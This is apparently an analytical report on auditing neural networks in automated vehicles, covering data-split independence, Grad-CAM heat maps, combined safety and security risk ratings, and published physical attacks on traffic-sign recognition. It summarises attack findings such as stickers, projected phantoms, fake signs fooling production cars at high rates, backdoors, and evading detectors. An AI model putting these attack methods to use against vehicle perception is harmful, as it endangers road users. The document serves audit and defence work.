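Stallkamp and colleagues knew of this danger and kept all pictures of any one sign in the same set, because otherwise the sets "could not be considered stochastically independent". They also point to earlier research where it was unclear whether this had been done. One group had reported an accuracy of 95.5% on about 36,000 pictures of Spanish signs after a random split that preserved only the class proportions.

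So a network trained and tested on the official GTSRB sets should avoid this problem. The risk returns when developers set aside some of the training pictures for tuning the network. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute that publishes GTSRB, the training pictures come grouped by physical sign. Instead of only reviewing documents, the auditors could therefore have used a short program, which anyone could rerun, to count the signs with pictures in more than one set. The count should be zero.

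Alagarswamy and colleagues advise keeping all pictures of one scene in the same set, which the official split may not fully do. Stallkamp and colleagues kept all pictures of each sign together but otherwise assigned signs at random within each class, so two different signs on one post could end up in different sets, with the same light, weather and background. The effect is probably much smaller than if two pictures of the same sign were in different sets, but nobody has measured it for this network.

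Independence also has a limited purpose, which is to keep a developer from overestimating performance on similar data. All the GTSRB pictures come from daytime drives in Germany in three months of one year, and three independent sets can all lack other conditions, such as snow. The BSI later drafted a separate catalogue on the quality of training data, with 143 metrics and methods, according to heise's *Data quality*. Unlike Requirement 30, the catalogue addresses whether the data cover the relevant characteristics, including rare combinations of them.

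### Requirement 33 and the heat maps

For Requirement 33, the auditors specified that the network's decision should depend on the sign's figure, colours or shape, and checked this with Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps.

Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer of a network, the last one that still has a spatial layout. This layer consists of a stack of small grids *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on, each of which responds to some visual pattern wherever it occurs in the picture. Let *s* be the network's score for the class in question, for example "stop sign". The method first calculates how strongly *s* would react to a small change at each position of grid *A*ₖ, and averages this over all positions to get a weight *w*ₖ. It then adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values:

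*H* = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ*A*ₖ).

The result *H* is a coarse map of the places that raised the score. Software enlarges it to the size of the picture and colours the highest values red.

The auditors did this for 60 random pictures from each class, or 2,580 in all. In every class the red area was around the centre of the picture, where the sign is. They concluded that the network relied on the sign, and they gave a pass.

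This is weak evidence, because the network had little else to rely on. GTSRB pictures are close crops with a border of 10% (at least five pixels) around the sign. If the border is 10% of the sign's width on each side, the box around the sign fills about 69% of the picture. A network that had learned something wrong about signs would probably still produce a red centre. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention that auditors could automatically test how much background the network uses, which would be an improvement. GTSRB supplies the coordinates of each sign, so auditors could calculate the share of the heat inside the box and compare it with the 69% that an evenly spread map would give. Pictures in which the sign is off-centre would be especially informative, since the red area should move with the sign.

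A red centre also doesn't show which details there the network used. In a standard ResNet-18 with 224 by 224 pixel images as input, the last convolutional layer has only 7 by 7 positions. That is far too coarse to show which strokes the network used to distinguish a 3 from an 8, and confusions between speed limits are among the typical errors on this dataset. The heat map could be red in the right place even when the network misclassifies the number. Comparing heat maps for correct and incorrect classifications would have been a simple way to check whether they differ. If they look the same, they can't help an auditor find errors.

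A separate problem is that heat maps may not reflect the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed two tests. One replaces the trained parameters with random numbers, and the other trains the network on randomly shuffled labels. Both leave the network without any useful learning, so the heat map should change a lot. Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed much the same. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the two methods that failed are essentially edge detectors, which trace the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network has learned.

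The auditors therefore chose one of the better methods. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* calls these tests the bare minimum for an explanation method, and even that is disputed. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that some of the original results may be due to the tasks the researchers used rather than faults in the heat-map methods. They conclude that evaluating such maps by anything better than ad hoc visual inspection remains a fundamental challenge. The audit relied on visual inspection. Repeating the first sanity check on the traffic-sign network would have taken little work. If a version with random parameters also produced red centres, the 2,580 heat maps would be worthless as evidence.

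An auditor who wants to know whether a network relies on the background can also change the background and see what happens. *Noise or Signal* (2020) presents experiments of this kind on photographs of nine types of object. Networks trained on backgrounds alone classified about 40–50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, against 11% for guessing. The researchers then put objects onto backgrounds from other pictures and measured

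background gap = accuracy with backgrounds from the same class − accuracy with random backgrounds.

A large gap means that the network depends on the background. The same test would suit traffic signs, particularly with wider crops, since a yield sign usually stands at a junction and a 120 km/h sign beside a fast road. It gives a number that an auditor can compare with a limit, without anyone having to interpret colours. But it wouldn't show how the network reads the digits, so it covers only part of what Requirement 33 is for.

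### What the trial leaves untested

Alagarswamy and colleagues conclude that auditors can make the requirements specific enough to give meaningful results. This seems fair for Requirement 7, because they turned a general demand into two measurements that a network can fail, and this one did. The trial supports their conclusion less well for the other two requirements, because it included no network that should have failed them. The auditors could have tested whether the procedure catches such a network by training a second one on a badly split dataset, or on pictures with a telltale mark in one corner. Alagarswamy and colleagues mention two networks in their conclusion, but describe the set-up and results of only one.

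They were also auditing their own work and had access to everything. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, distinguish three kinds of auditor access. Black-box access, which is enough for the rain test, only lets the auditor feed in inputs and see the outputs. Standard PGD and Grad-CAM need white-box access to the parameters and intermediate calculations. Requirement 30 needs the third kind, access to documents, code and data from outside the network. A test house repeating this small audit on a commercial product would have to get nearly everything from the supplier, which may regard much of it as a trade secret.

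### From the trial to a guideline

Alagarswamy and colleagues wanted to apply the remaining requirements, test on real hardware, replace the bare classifier with a more realistic system, add at least one further use case and eventually audit industrial products in operation. According to B2B Cyber Security, the follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was meant to promote the practical use of such tests in automated driving, after the first project had shown in simulation that they were feasible. Von Twickel's June 2023 slides for the BSI present both projects as part of a larger plan, in which the office would write guidelines for particular domains, develop modular guidelines for AI in general, and use the results to inform standards and regulation.

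WP.29, the UN's vehicle forum, adopted general considerations on AI in vehicles in June 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, these recommend that manufacturers validate and assess AI systems before deployment, and that software updates not significantly modify a certified function without a new certification. The point about updates would matter after an audit like this one, because the obvious repair for a network that fails in the rain is to retrain it on rainy pictures, and retraining changes parameters throughout the network. The old heat maps and accuracy figures then no longer apply, and the auditor has to start again.

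In January 2025, the BSI submitted a technical guideline to GRVA, the WP.29 working party on automated and connected vehicles, that covers how to assess AI. GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* lists the guideline and a companion document on the agenda for an exchange of views on AI. The BSI submitted both on 20 January, the opening day of the session and almost three months after the deadline for official documents, so they were material for discussion and not a draft regulation. The guideline's title refers only to security, so it is unclear how far the guideline helps with natural disturbances such as rain.

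The BSI's 2026 draft of A5, the "AI Audit and Assurance Assessment Architecture", takes a different approach. usd reports that it follows the method of C5, the BSI's audit catalogue for cloud services, and builds on the international auditing standard ISAE 3000. The BSI invited comments until 31 August 2026. An audit of this type produces a report, which customers can use to make up their own minds. In its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, which describes an earlier scheme, the BSI warns that a report doesn't by itself imply that robustness or explainability is appropriate for the customer's application. Customers have to evaluate that themselves and bear any remaining risk. This may work for a company that buys a cloud service, but the people most exposed to a driverless shuttle include pedestrians, who aren't customers and won't read the report. An approval authority would have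 to do the evaluation for them.

European work on robustness standards is also still at an early stage. The project list of DIN, the German standards institute, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on the part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* that covers robustness. The responsible committee deals with AI in general, so the result is unlikely to set a minimum score for recognising traffic signs in the rain.

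Owotogbe and colleagues searched the research literature for what a robustness audit should include. They narrowed 2,890 records to 74 and derived 43 general requirements, which they asked 128 practitioners to rate. About 81% of the ratings expressed agreement, and the comments led to a 44th requirement, on components from outside suppliers, which the practitioners did not rate. One of the study's premises is that a robustness claim must name the thing under test, the conditions and the acceptance criterion, and that evidence for one condition doesn't carry over to others. By this measure, the 2023 rain test lacked only a stated severity of rain, while the PGD test lacked a definition of the budget and an account of what the attacker knows and can do. The ratings show that practitioners find the original 43 requirements relevant, but not that audits based on them catch unsafe systems. Owotogbe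 and colleagues have not yet tried the requirements in a real audit.

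## How one risk analysis treats five weaknesses of neural networks

The auditors of the traffic-sign network chose ASIL A, the lowest risk class, for a display that a driver can ignore. A network that finds pedestrians for a driverless shuttle needs its own risk analysis. Pavlitska and two colleagues in Karlsruhe, Christopher Gerking and Marius Zöllner, carried out a risk analysis for a camera-based perception module. They applied the HARA of ISO 26262 for harm from malfunctions and, in parallel, the TARA of ISO/SAE 21434 for harm from attackers. Manufacturers already know both procedures, so they could repeat the analysis without waiting for an AI-specific rule.

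### The five weaknesses

The analysis covers vehicles at Level 3 and above in which perception, planning and control are separate stages. Its list of weaknesses comes from a 2020 paper by Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger.

Lack of generalisation means a network does badly on inputs unlike its training data. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, give the example of electric scooters, which many datasets don't contain. A network would generally classify someone riding one as a pedestrian, and a planner that expects walking pace could then misjudge where the rider will be in two seconds.

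Lack of efficiency matters mainly because it delays the network's output. Large networks need a lot of computing power, which is scarce in a vehicle. If a crowded junction delays the output by 0.2 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres further before it starts to brake. Developers can prune a network, which means removing some of its parameters, but this typically makes it less accurate or less robust.

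Lack of explainability means people can't follow how the network reached its output. When a shuttle brakes on an empty road, its engineers may never find out whether the cause was a shadow, a reflection or a stain on the lens.

A network lacks plausibility when it assigns high confidence to something that contradicts physics or common sense, such as a pedestrian floating above the road. It lacks robustness when a disturbance in the input worsens its performance. For example, a sticker on the back of a van might cause the network to classify the road as empty.

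Pavlitska attributes such weaknesses partly to "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, and partly to "nature", the way DNNs work. Better data can often fix the first kind. It may do little against adversarial attacks if, as some researchers think, these exploit the shape of a network's boundaries between classes. A rule requiring only better training data would then leave part of the problem unsolved.

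Abrecht and colleagues, who work for the supplier Bosch, instead list fourteen "safety concerns" in four groups, which cover the open world in which the vehicle drives, the data, the network itself and its evaluation. They argue that developers must find the cause of a wrong output, because the same error can have different causes that need different repairs. Suppose a network fails to recognise a stop sign. If the cause is an adversarial patch, a second sensor might help. If the sign has a new design, the developers need new data or a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs. If the network mistakes the new sign for another one that also requires stopping, the vehicle stops and no hazard arises. The five-part list puts new vehicles, new signs and gaps in data collection under generalisation, although different teams may have to deal with them. Its advantage is that three people can take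 every entry through both procedures.

### From the camera to the attacker

Both procedures start by defining the "item", the system under analysis. Here, the item is a module that takes camera images and passes the planner either a list of objects or a map that labels every pixel.

In the HARA, the analyst then asks how each weakness could make the module malfunction and what hazardous event might follow. In the TARA, the analyst asks what an attacker might want to compromise. Pavlitska lists six such assets and examines three: the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the network and its outputs. Each weakness threatens some property of an asset. The outputs have integrity if nobody falsifies them, and availability if they reach the planner on time. For explainability, the threatened property is non-repudiation, which means that an event leaves evidence nobody can later deny.

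The last step before the ratings is to write down hazards and threat scenarios. For the efficiency weakness, the hazard is that perception comes too late for the vehicle to brake or steer. The matching threat is that an attacker uses flickering lights to change the scene faster than the network can process it. This pairing is the best argument for joining the two procedures, because a safety team that knew only about the hazard might measure the delay in ordinary traffic, where it could be harmless, and never test a scene designed to slow the network down.

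Pavlitska excludes the runtime environment, the calibration data and the pipeline for training and updating the model, because Pavlitska considers that the weaknesses of DNNs don't directly affect these three assets. Excluding the training pipeline is odd, because data poisoning enters there and is one of the most serious threats in the analysis. The analysis includes poisoning under the behaviour of the network instead, but doesn't separately examine the pipeline, where an engineer would have to stop it. It doesn't cover model extraction at all.

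### Why removing the driver raises the class

HARA gives each hazardous event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive). Exposure goes up to E4 and describes how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could happen. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains controllability as the ability of an average driver, in suitable condition and with standard training, to avoid the harm. It also gives a simple rule for the ASIL:

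| S + E + C | Class |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less, or any rating of zero | No ASIL |

Engineers label functions in the last row QM, for quality management.

Suppose a network misses a pedestrian crossing a city street. The pedestrian could die (S3), and pedestrians cross in front of the vehicle on nearly every trip (E4). If an attentive driver can usually brake in time (C2), the ratings add up to 9 and the hazard is ASIL C. If nobody can intervene (C3), they add up to 10 and the hazard is ASIL D, which carries the strictest requirements. A network that was acceptable in an assistance system may therefore not be acceptable at Level 4, even if its performance hasn't changed.

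The ASIL indicates how strict a function's safety requirements must be, not how well the network performs. Exposure measures how often pedestrians cross the road, whether or not the network detects them. A network that misses one pedestrian in ten therefore has the same ASIL as one that misses one in a billion.

### The ratings

For safety, Pavlitska rates three of the weaknesses C3. When perception is late, the driver has no time to override the system. When a lack of explanation keeps a failure hidden, the driver doesn't know that anything is wrong. With adversarial inputs, a Level 4 vehicle has no driver to fall back on. Pavlitska rates implausible outputs C2 because the driver may be able to regain control.

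The security ratings combine the impact of an attack with its feasibility. A high impact and medium feasibility, for example, make a high risk.

| Weakness | Threat | Risk | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | An unfamiliar object makes the network fail | High | More varied training data, detection of unfamiliar inputs |
| Generalisation | A shift in the data leads to missed objects | High | Uncertainty estimates, retraining |
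| Efficiency | Fast-changing scenes slow perception down | Medium | Faster models, better scheduling |
| Efficiency | Late outputs disturb the planner | Low | Accept the risk and monitor it |
| Explainability | Nobody can trace a misclassification that an attacker caused | Medium | Explanation methods, logging |
| Plausibility | An object that makes no sense prompts a wrong manoeuvre | Medium | Plausibility constraints |
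| Robustness | A crafted object adds noise to the sensor data | High | Robust training, attack detection |
| Robustness | Manipulated images poison the training data | High | Checks on the integrity of the dataset |
| Robustness | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High | Training on attacked examples, physical robustness |

The HARA ends with a safety goal for each weakness. The goal for efficiency is to deliver perception results within safety-critical deadlines, and the goal for generalisation is to detect objects reliably in diverse and previously unseen scenarios. None of the goals includes a number, which is the same gap as in Requirement 7 of the German catalogue.

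### Hidden failures

Pavlitska accepts that lack of explainability isn't directly hazardous and treats it as something that hides other problems. For example, a network might learn to recognise stop signs partly by the junction behind them. It would do well in tests, since nearly all stop signs stand at junctions, but then miss a temporary stop sign at roadworks on an open road. The hazard would be the missed sign, and nobody would have found the flaw earlier because they couldn't explain how the network recognised signs.

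It might therefore be better to treat explainability as a factor in every other row than to give it its own row. A separate row encourages manufacturers to address explainability in isolation, for instance by adding heat maps that nobody uses to look for missed signs.

Similarly, in security, an attacker who causes a misclassification benefits if investigators can't distinguish it from an ordinary error. The NIS Cooperation Group's *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a risk assessment by EU member states with the European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, independently supports this. It reports no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's onboard AI, but adds that the systems' complexity would make such an attack difficult to prove and attribute. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

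Logging probably helps more here than explaining the network's decisions. If the vehicle stores the camera images from the seconds before a crash, investigators can run them through the network again and reproduce the error. They can also look for a sticker in the images without needing to know why it fooled the network.

### Floating pedestrians

Pavlitska finds that implausible outputs have a relatively low safety impact but pose a higher security risk. When a network accidentally detects an obstacle that isn't there, a driver may be able to correct the manoeuvre. An attacker, however, can choose an object that the network accepts as valid but that makes no sense in the scene and doesn't trigger the usual safety responses.

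The safety part of this finding depends partly on the C2 rating, which is hard to justify at Level 3 or Level 4. At Level 4 no driver can regain control, and at Level 3 an error made with high confidence triggers no request to take over. Changing the rating to C3 adds one to the sum, which raises the hazard by one class if the sum was already 6 or more. For example, braking hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there might be rated S3, E3 and C2, which gives ASIL B. With nobody at the wheel, the rating would change to C3 and the hazard to ASIL C.

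The security half of the analysis rates threats relative to one another and puts this one at only medium, below the threats from poor generalisation and poor robustness, because a monitored system would detect such objects. The safety half uses ASIL letters instead, and nobody has defined how these compare with a "medium" security risk.

The proposed treatment, plausibility constraints, could also cause the vehicle to ignore real people. A simple filter that rejects any pedestrian whose feet don't touch the ground would remove the floating pedestrian, but possibly also a child on someone's shoulders or a worker on a lifting platform. It would be safer for the vehicle to slow down for an implausible object while another sensor checks it, though an attacker could easily exploit this to slow traffic.

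### How solid the ratings are

The main limitation, which Pavlitska acknowledges, is that the ratings are the three researchers' own judgement. They had no incident data or wider panel of experts to check the ratings. The analysis is deliberately qualitative, covers only cameras and aims to show where closer study is worthwhile. Rough ratings may be enough for that purpose, and a better-informed panel would probably not rank robustness last.

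Some individual ratings still look doubtful. The feasibility of attacks on generalisation is rated medium because the necessary inputs are rare. Rarity makes accidents less likely, since a vehicle seldom meets a sofa on the motorway by chance, but it hardly hinders an attacker, who can put one there deliberately.

HARA may also not be the right tool, because many of these hazards involve no fault and so fall under ISO 21448 rather than ISO 26262. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) at the chip company Qualcomm, analyses a Level 2 feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that perception mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. Their HARA rated this hazard S2, E2 and C2 and classed it as QM, on the grounds that the driver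 is responsible for activating the feature safely. However, ISO 21448 calls for an assessment of the remaining risk for any hazard with severity and controllability ratings above zero, so the same event needed further work.

If the vehicle were driverless and wrongly determined that it was inside its ODD, the ratings would be S2, E2 and C3, which give ASIL A, still the lowest class. An analyst who relied on the ASIL alone could easily underestimate what the network has to achieve.

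Abbaspour and colleagues also derive example requirements with numbers, which Pavlitska doesn't attempt. The network must judge correctly at least 99% of the time whether the vehicle is inside its ODD, and must make no more than one false judgement in ten hours. It must also update its confidence at least five times a second. If every update counts as a judgement, 99% accuracy allows an average of one error every 20 seconds, or 1,800 in ten hours. One error in ten hours would require an accuracy of about 99.9994%. Abbaspour and colleagues offer the numbers only as a proof of concept, but the mismatch shows that precise figures can be as arbitrary as verbal ratings, although other people can check them.

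### One sticker, several ratings

Other analysts have rated some of the same attacks, so it is possible to see how much depends on the method. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, assessed 35 papers on attacks against vehicle cameras with criteria from ISO/SAE 21434. They scored impact *I* and feasibility *F* from 1 to 4 and combined them into a risk from 1 to 5. With the rounding done last, as their results require, the formula is

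*R* = max(round(5 · *I* · *F* / 16), 1).

Projector attacks scored 5 because they can have severe effects and require no knowledge of the network's internals. Attacks using printed images or stickers scored 2 or 3, mostly because they require that knowledge.

*Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty and Chen, 2024) reached nearly the opposite ranking. It surveyed 56 papers and assessed how likely a real attacker would be to choose each of eight types of attack. Each attack is rated 1, 2/3 or 1/3 for how easy it is to set up, how well it escapes notice and how cheap it is, and the three values are multiplied to give its score. A printed photograph of a road user scores 1, since anyone can make one and pass it off as an advertisement. An adversarial patch scores 0.67, because its strange pattern is a little more conspicuous. A projector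 is expensive, visible and hard to set up, so it scores (1/3)³, or about 0.04, and shares last place.

The sticker that Pavlitska rates as a high risk is therefore a fairly low risk by the method of Kühr and colleagues, while Chakraborty and Chen rate patches of this kind as the second most likely attack. These ratings don't directly contradict each other, because Chakraborty and Chen leave out the damage and the attacker's knowledge and call their values subjective, and because a photograph of a pedestrian is easier to produce than an image with a calculated perturbation. But a manufacturer who had to show an authority that the sticker risk was low could cite one published method in support, and a critic could use another to dispute it. To get comparable assessments, regulators would have to set the rating criteria as well as require a TARA.

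A larger and more authoritative panel of national experts, convened by the NIS Cooperation Group, identified and rated 107 risks. Fourteen received the highest combined rating given, critical impact with medium likelihood. These included adversarial techniques against the driving system and tampering by a hostile state during training. This agrees with the high ratings for adversarial inputs and poisoned data from Karlsruhe, although the national experts also had no recorded attacks on onboard AI to go by. *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles* (Grosse and Alahi, 2024) calls for more realistic security evaluations and more research on attacks during training.

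Part of the risk can be measured. Klemenc and Trittenbach (2023), in *Selecting Models based on the Risk of Damage Caused by Adversarial Attacks*, complained that regulation demanded an assessment of adversarial risk without explaining how to make one. They proposed to estimate

*P*(damage) = *P*(attack succeeds) × *P*(nobody detects it, given that it succeeds).

The tester runs a set of attacks on sample images, keeps the smallest change to each image that fools the network, and counts how many of these changes a person or program fails to detect. For example, if 30% of the attacks succeed and a person overlooks a fifth of those, the probability of damage is 6%. If nobody is looking and the vehicle has no automatic monitor, the probability is 30%, so the absence of a driver matters here much as it does in the ASIL. The estimate covers only the attacks that the tester tried and applies only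 if somebody attacks. The likelihood of an attack is a matter of judgement.

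## Attacks on traffic-sign recognition in production cars

The German proposal would require manufacturers to mitigate "known vulnerabilities" at Levels 4 and 5, but researchers have tried most published attacks only on research models. A guideline that covered every published attack would make manufacturers defend against some that may not work on any car. Tests on real cars can make the choice of which attacks to cover less arbitrary.

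### From stickers to phantoms

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues put black-and-white stickers on road signs and reliably misled research networks that classify signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered speed limit signs and a car in real driving conditions.

Nassi and colleagues (2020) used ordinary pictures instead of calculated patterns. In one of two experiments summarised by the NIS Cooperation Group, they inserted a road sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for a split second, and a Tesla's autopilot suddenly stopped the car in the middle of the road. In the other, they projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road, and the same autopilot braked. As with a speed limit sign projected onto a wall, the network recognised the image correctly, so making it more resistant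 to altered pixels wouldn't help.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so an attacker usually has to design a pattern on a public model and hope that it also fools the car. This is called a transfer attack. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested how well such attacks transfer to production cars.

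The researchers borrowed or rented four cars, which they don't identify. The four are among these models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. None of these is a Level 4 vehicle, and the researchers tested whether the car displayed the sign to its driver.

The researchers reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from the network, and designed each attack on two public models. They targeted stop signs, which two of the cars recognise, and 25 mph signs, which three recognise. The five pairs of car and sign, three attacks and two models gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Without stickers, the cars displayed the sign every time.

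| Hiding attack, by year of publication | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on the four cars |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 3 of 30 runs |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 3 of 30 runs |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 30 runs |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 6 of 90 runs (6.7%) |

The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop sign and on the same car, it worked in all three runs. The attack with the best published results failed in every test, so a guideline can't simply select the attacks with the highest published success rates.

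The overall rate is more reliable than the result for any single combination. If an attack fails in all three runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues think a few more runs would hardly change the results, since the car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach. That seems reasonable for the conditions they tested, but at 30 mph the car has much less time to detect the sign, which may help an attacker who wants to hide it.

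The researchers also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is the combined market share of all five brands in the study, but they tested only one model from each of four of those brands, so the true share could be lower.

### What happens when a car remembers a sign

To find out why so few attacks transferred, the researchers showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory every time and dropped it only after passing the place where it had stood. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

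This memory makes it harder to hide a sign, because the attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. Faking a sign becomes easier, since one false detection is enough. Suppose that the approach consists of *m* short stretches, each long enough for the car to memorise a sign, and that the attack works in stretch *j* with probability *q*ⱼ. If the stretches are independent,

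*P*(sign stays hidden) = *q*₁ · *q*₂ · … · *q*ₘ

*P*(car accepts a fake) = 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) … (1 − *q*ₘ).

With a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, a hiding attack succeeds overall 3% of the time and a faking attack 97% of the time. Earlier research usually measured the average success rate per image, which would be 50% for both.

Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to outdoor measurements with six research models. The average success rate of the three hiding attacks fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. For two attacks that one team published in 2019, the formulas gave success rates of 12.4% for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for faking one.

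The stretches probably aren't independent, however. A sticker that fools a network at 20 metres is more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres too, so the true rate for hiding attacks should be higher than the formula gives. Memory also can't fully explain the results on the four cars. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop sign, while the car that failed to display the stop sign in two combinations has a memory. With only four cars, this may be a coincidence, but other differences between the systems must also matter.

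Two members of the team later worked on fake signs. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced images that people see as logos or graffiti but networks recognise as traffic signs. The attack succeeded 97% of the time on the commercial systems of two leading car brands. The difference from 6.7% fits the prediction about memory, although the newer method probably explains part of the difference.

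Using fake signs is also more practical for an attacker than altering real ones. Ma and colleagues point out that fake signs can appear on a billboard or the back of a van, whereas a routine inspection would reveal stickers on a real sign. A false 5 km/h limit on a motorway could make an automated car brake hard in front of other traffic. A guideline that only required a vehicle to recognise damaged or altered signs would not cover this attack.

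### How close each threat is to the road

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, propose four levels of concreteness for attacks on a vehicle's AI:

- Level I: somebody has shown the vulnerability in a type of AI that vehicles use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection.
- Level II: the demonstration concerns a driving task, such as classifying traffic signs.
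- Level III: the attack works on a vehicle or a similar test platform under safe conditions.
- Level IV: the vulnerability has affected a vehicle on the road.

Attacks on traffic-sign recognition are unrelated to the SAE levels of automation. An attack can appear at Level 3 or 4 without having been studied at the lower levels.

The tests on production cars clearly put evasion attacks at Level III, although most of the examples that Fernández Llorca and colleagues list are at Level II. They also list a few real incidents with vision systems but consider them probably accidental, and the EU risk assessment of January 2026 found no recorded attack on onboard AI. Evasion has therefore apparently not reached Level IV.

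Most of the evidence on poisoning is at Level II. One study reached Level III by planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger, like the yellow sticky note in the BSI's example) in a lane detector on a small test vehicle. Fernández Llorca and colleagues consider backdoors more dangerous than poisoning that worsens overall performance, which a developer would probably notice before putting the network into production.

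They don't assign a level to model theft. One study showed that an attacker can copy some AI components by observing the data that passes through a type of hardware connection found in automated vehicles, which suggests Level II, or perhaps III. No models had been reported stolen from vehicles, and they would let the model's owner decide whether to have this risk audited. That is a bit too lax, because an attacker with a stolen copy would not have to transfer an attack from another model, which failed in 28 of the 30 combinations.

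Level III seems a sensible threshold for a mandatory test. If regulators wait for Level IV, the first evidence may be a crash, and investigators may not be able to prove that an attack caused it. A Level II threshold would cover very many attacks, and the results on production cars suggest that many of them would fail. Backdoors need a different kind of rule even at Level III, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger can easily miss them.

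### Easier ways into a car

The BSI evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in the automotive sector from February 2024 to March 2025. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI: Cyber security in road traffic* (2025), most required physical access to the component or at least proximity to the vehicle, for example to connect over Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. In 18 reports (17%), an attacker could use the internet. heise online, in *BSI: "Digital attack surfaces in the automotive sector are rapidly expanding"*, adds that 46 of the 59 reports that the BSI classified came from security analyses or research, and that criminal exploitation was rather rare.

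The examples in the article are conventional security failures. Researchers combined twelve flaws in a Czech manufacturer's infotainment systems to install malware over Bluetooth. The flaws affected an estimated 1.4 million vehicles. A similar attack on a Japanese manufacturer's system could have given attackers control over functions such as steering. The BSI mentions manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a new risk, but neither the BSI nor the article links any of the 107 reports to an AI component.

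The count does not show that AI components are secure. People who find a flaw in Bluetooth software know how to report it, and the manufacturer can usually issue a patch. A printed pattern that fools a network some of the time is harder to report as a defect, and Fernández Llorca and colleagues write that many engineers see it as a performance issue rather than a security problem. Still, the count is a good reason not to let AI-specific mitigations replace ordinary security work, because an attacker who can take over the steering through the infotainment system does not need a fake sign.

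An attacker using Bluetooth has to be near each car, whereas one poster could affect every passing car that has a vulnerable network. But the poster stays in one place, while an attack over the internet could reach vehicles in many cities at once.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers generate attacked images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. The usual aim is to find parameters θ that minimise

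(1/*N*) Σ max *L*(*f*(*x*ᵢ + *d*; θ), *y*ᵢ),

where the maximum is over all changes *d* that the developer allows. The network therefore learns from the worst version of each image that the training procedure can find.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computing power because it has to attack every training image repeatedly as the network changes. It also usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images somewhat, since the network has to stop relying on details that are useful but easy to manipulate. The loss depends on the network and on the size of the allowed changes, so a manufacturer would have to measure it for its own system. A network that resists more stickers but misses more ordinary signs in the rain could be less safe overall, because rain is far more common than attacks.

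An attacker can respond with a kind of change that the developer didn't include in training. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, note that adversarially trained models can still fail against novel attacks. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that many defences give a false sense of security because they stop only specific attacks. Formal verification avoids this problem by proving that no change within a given limit can alter the output, but they consider it suitable only for small critical applications.

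### Detecting abnormal inputs

Another approach adds a detector for suspicious images without changing the network. Some detectors search for unusual regions in the image, while others check whether its content fits the network's label. When a detector flags an image, the vehicle can discard the result or slow down until it has a better view.

The network's accuracy stays the same, but the detector produces false alarms. If a camera takes 20 pictures a second and the detector wrongly rejects one in a thousand, it raises a false alarm every 50 seconds on average. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but also delay the response to a real attack. Because attacks are so rare, nearly all alarms will be false whatever the threshold, so the vehicle needs a response to alarms that is safe when nothing is wrong.

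An attacker who knows about the detector can look for an image that gets past both the detector and the network. Ma and colleagues explain that legible lettering, such as the word "STOP", had made some earlier fake signs easier to detect, and they designed their own images to avoid it.

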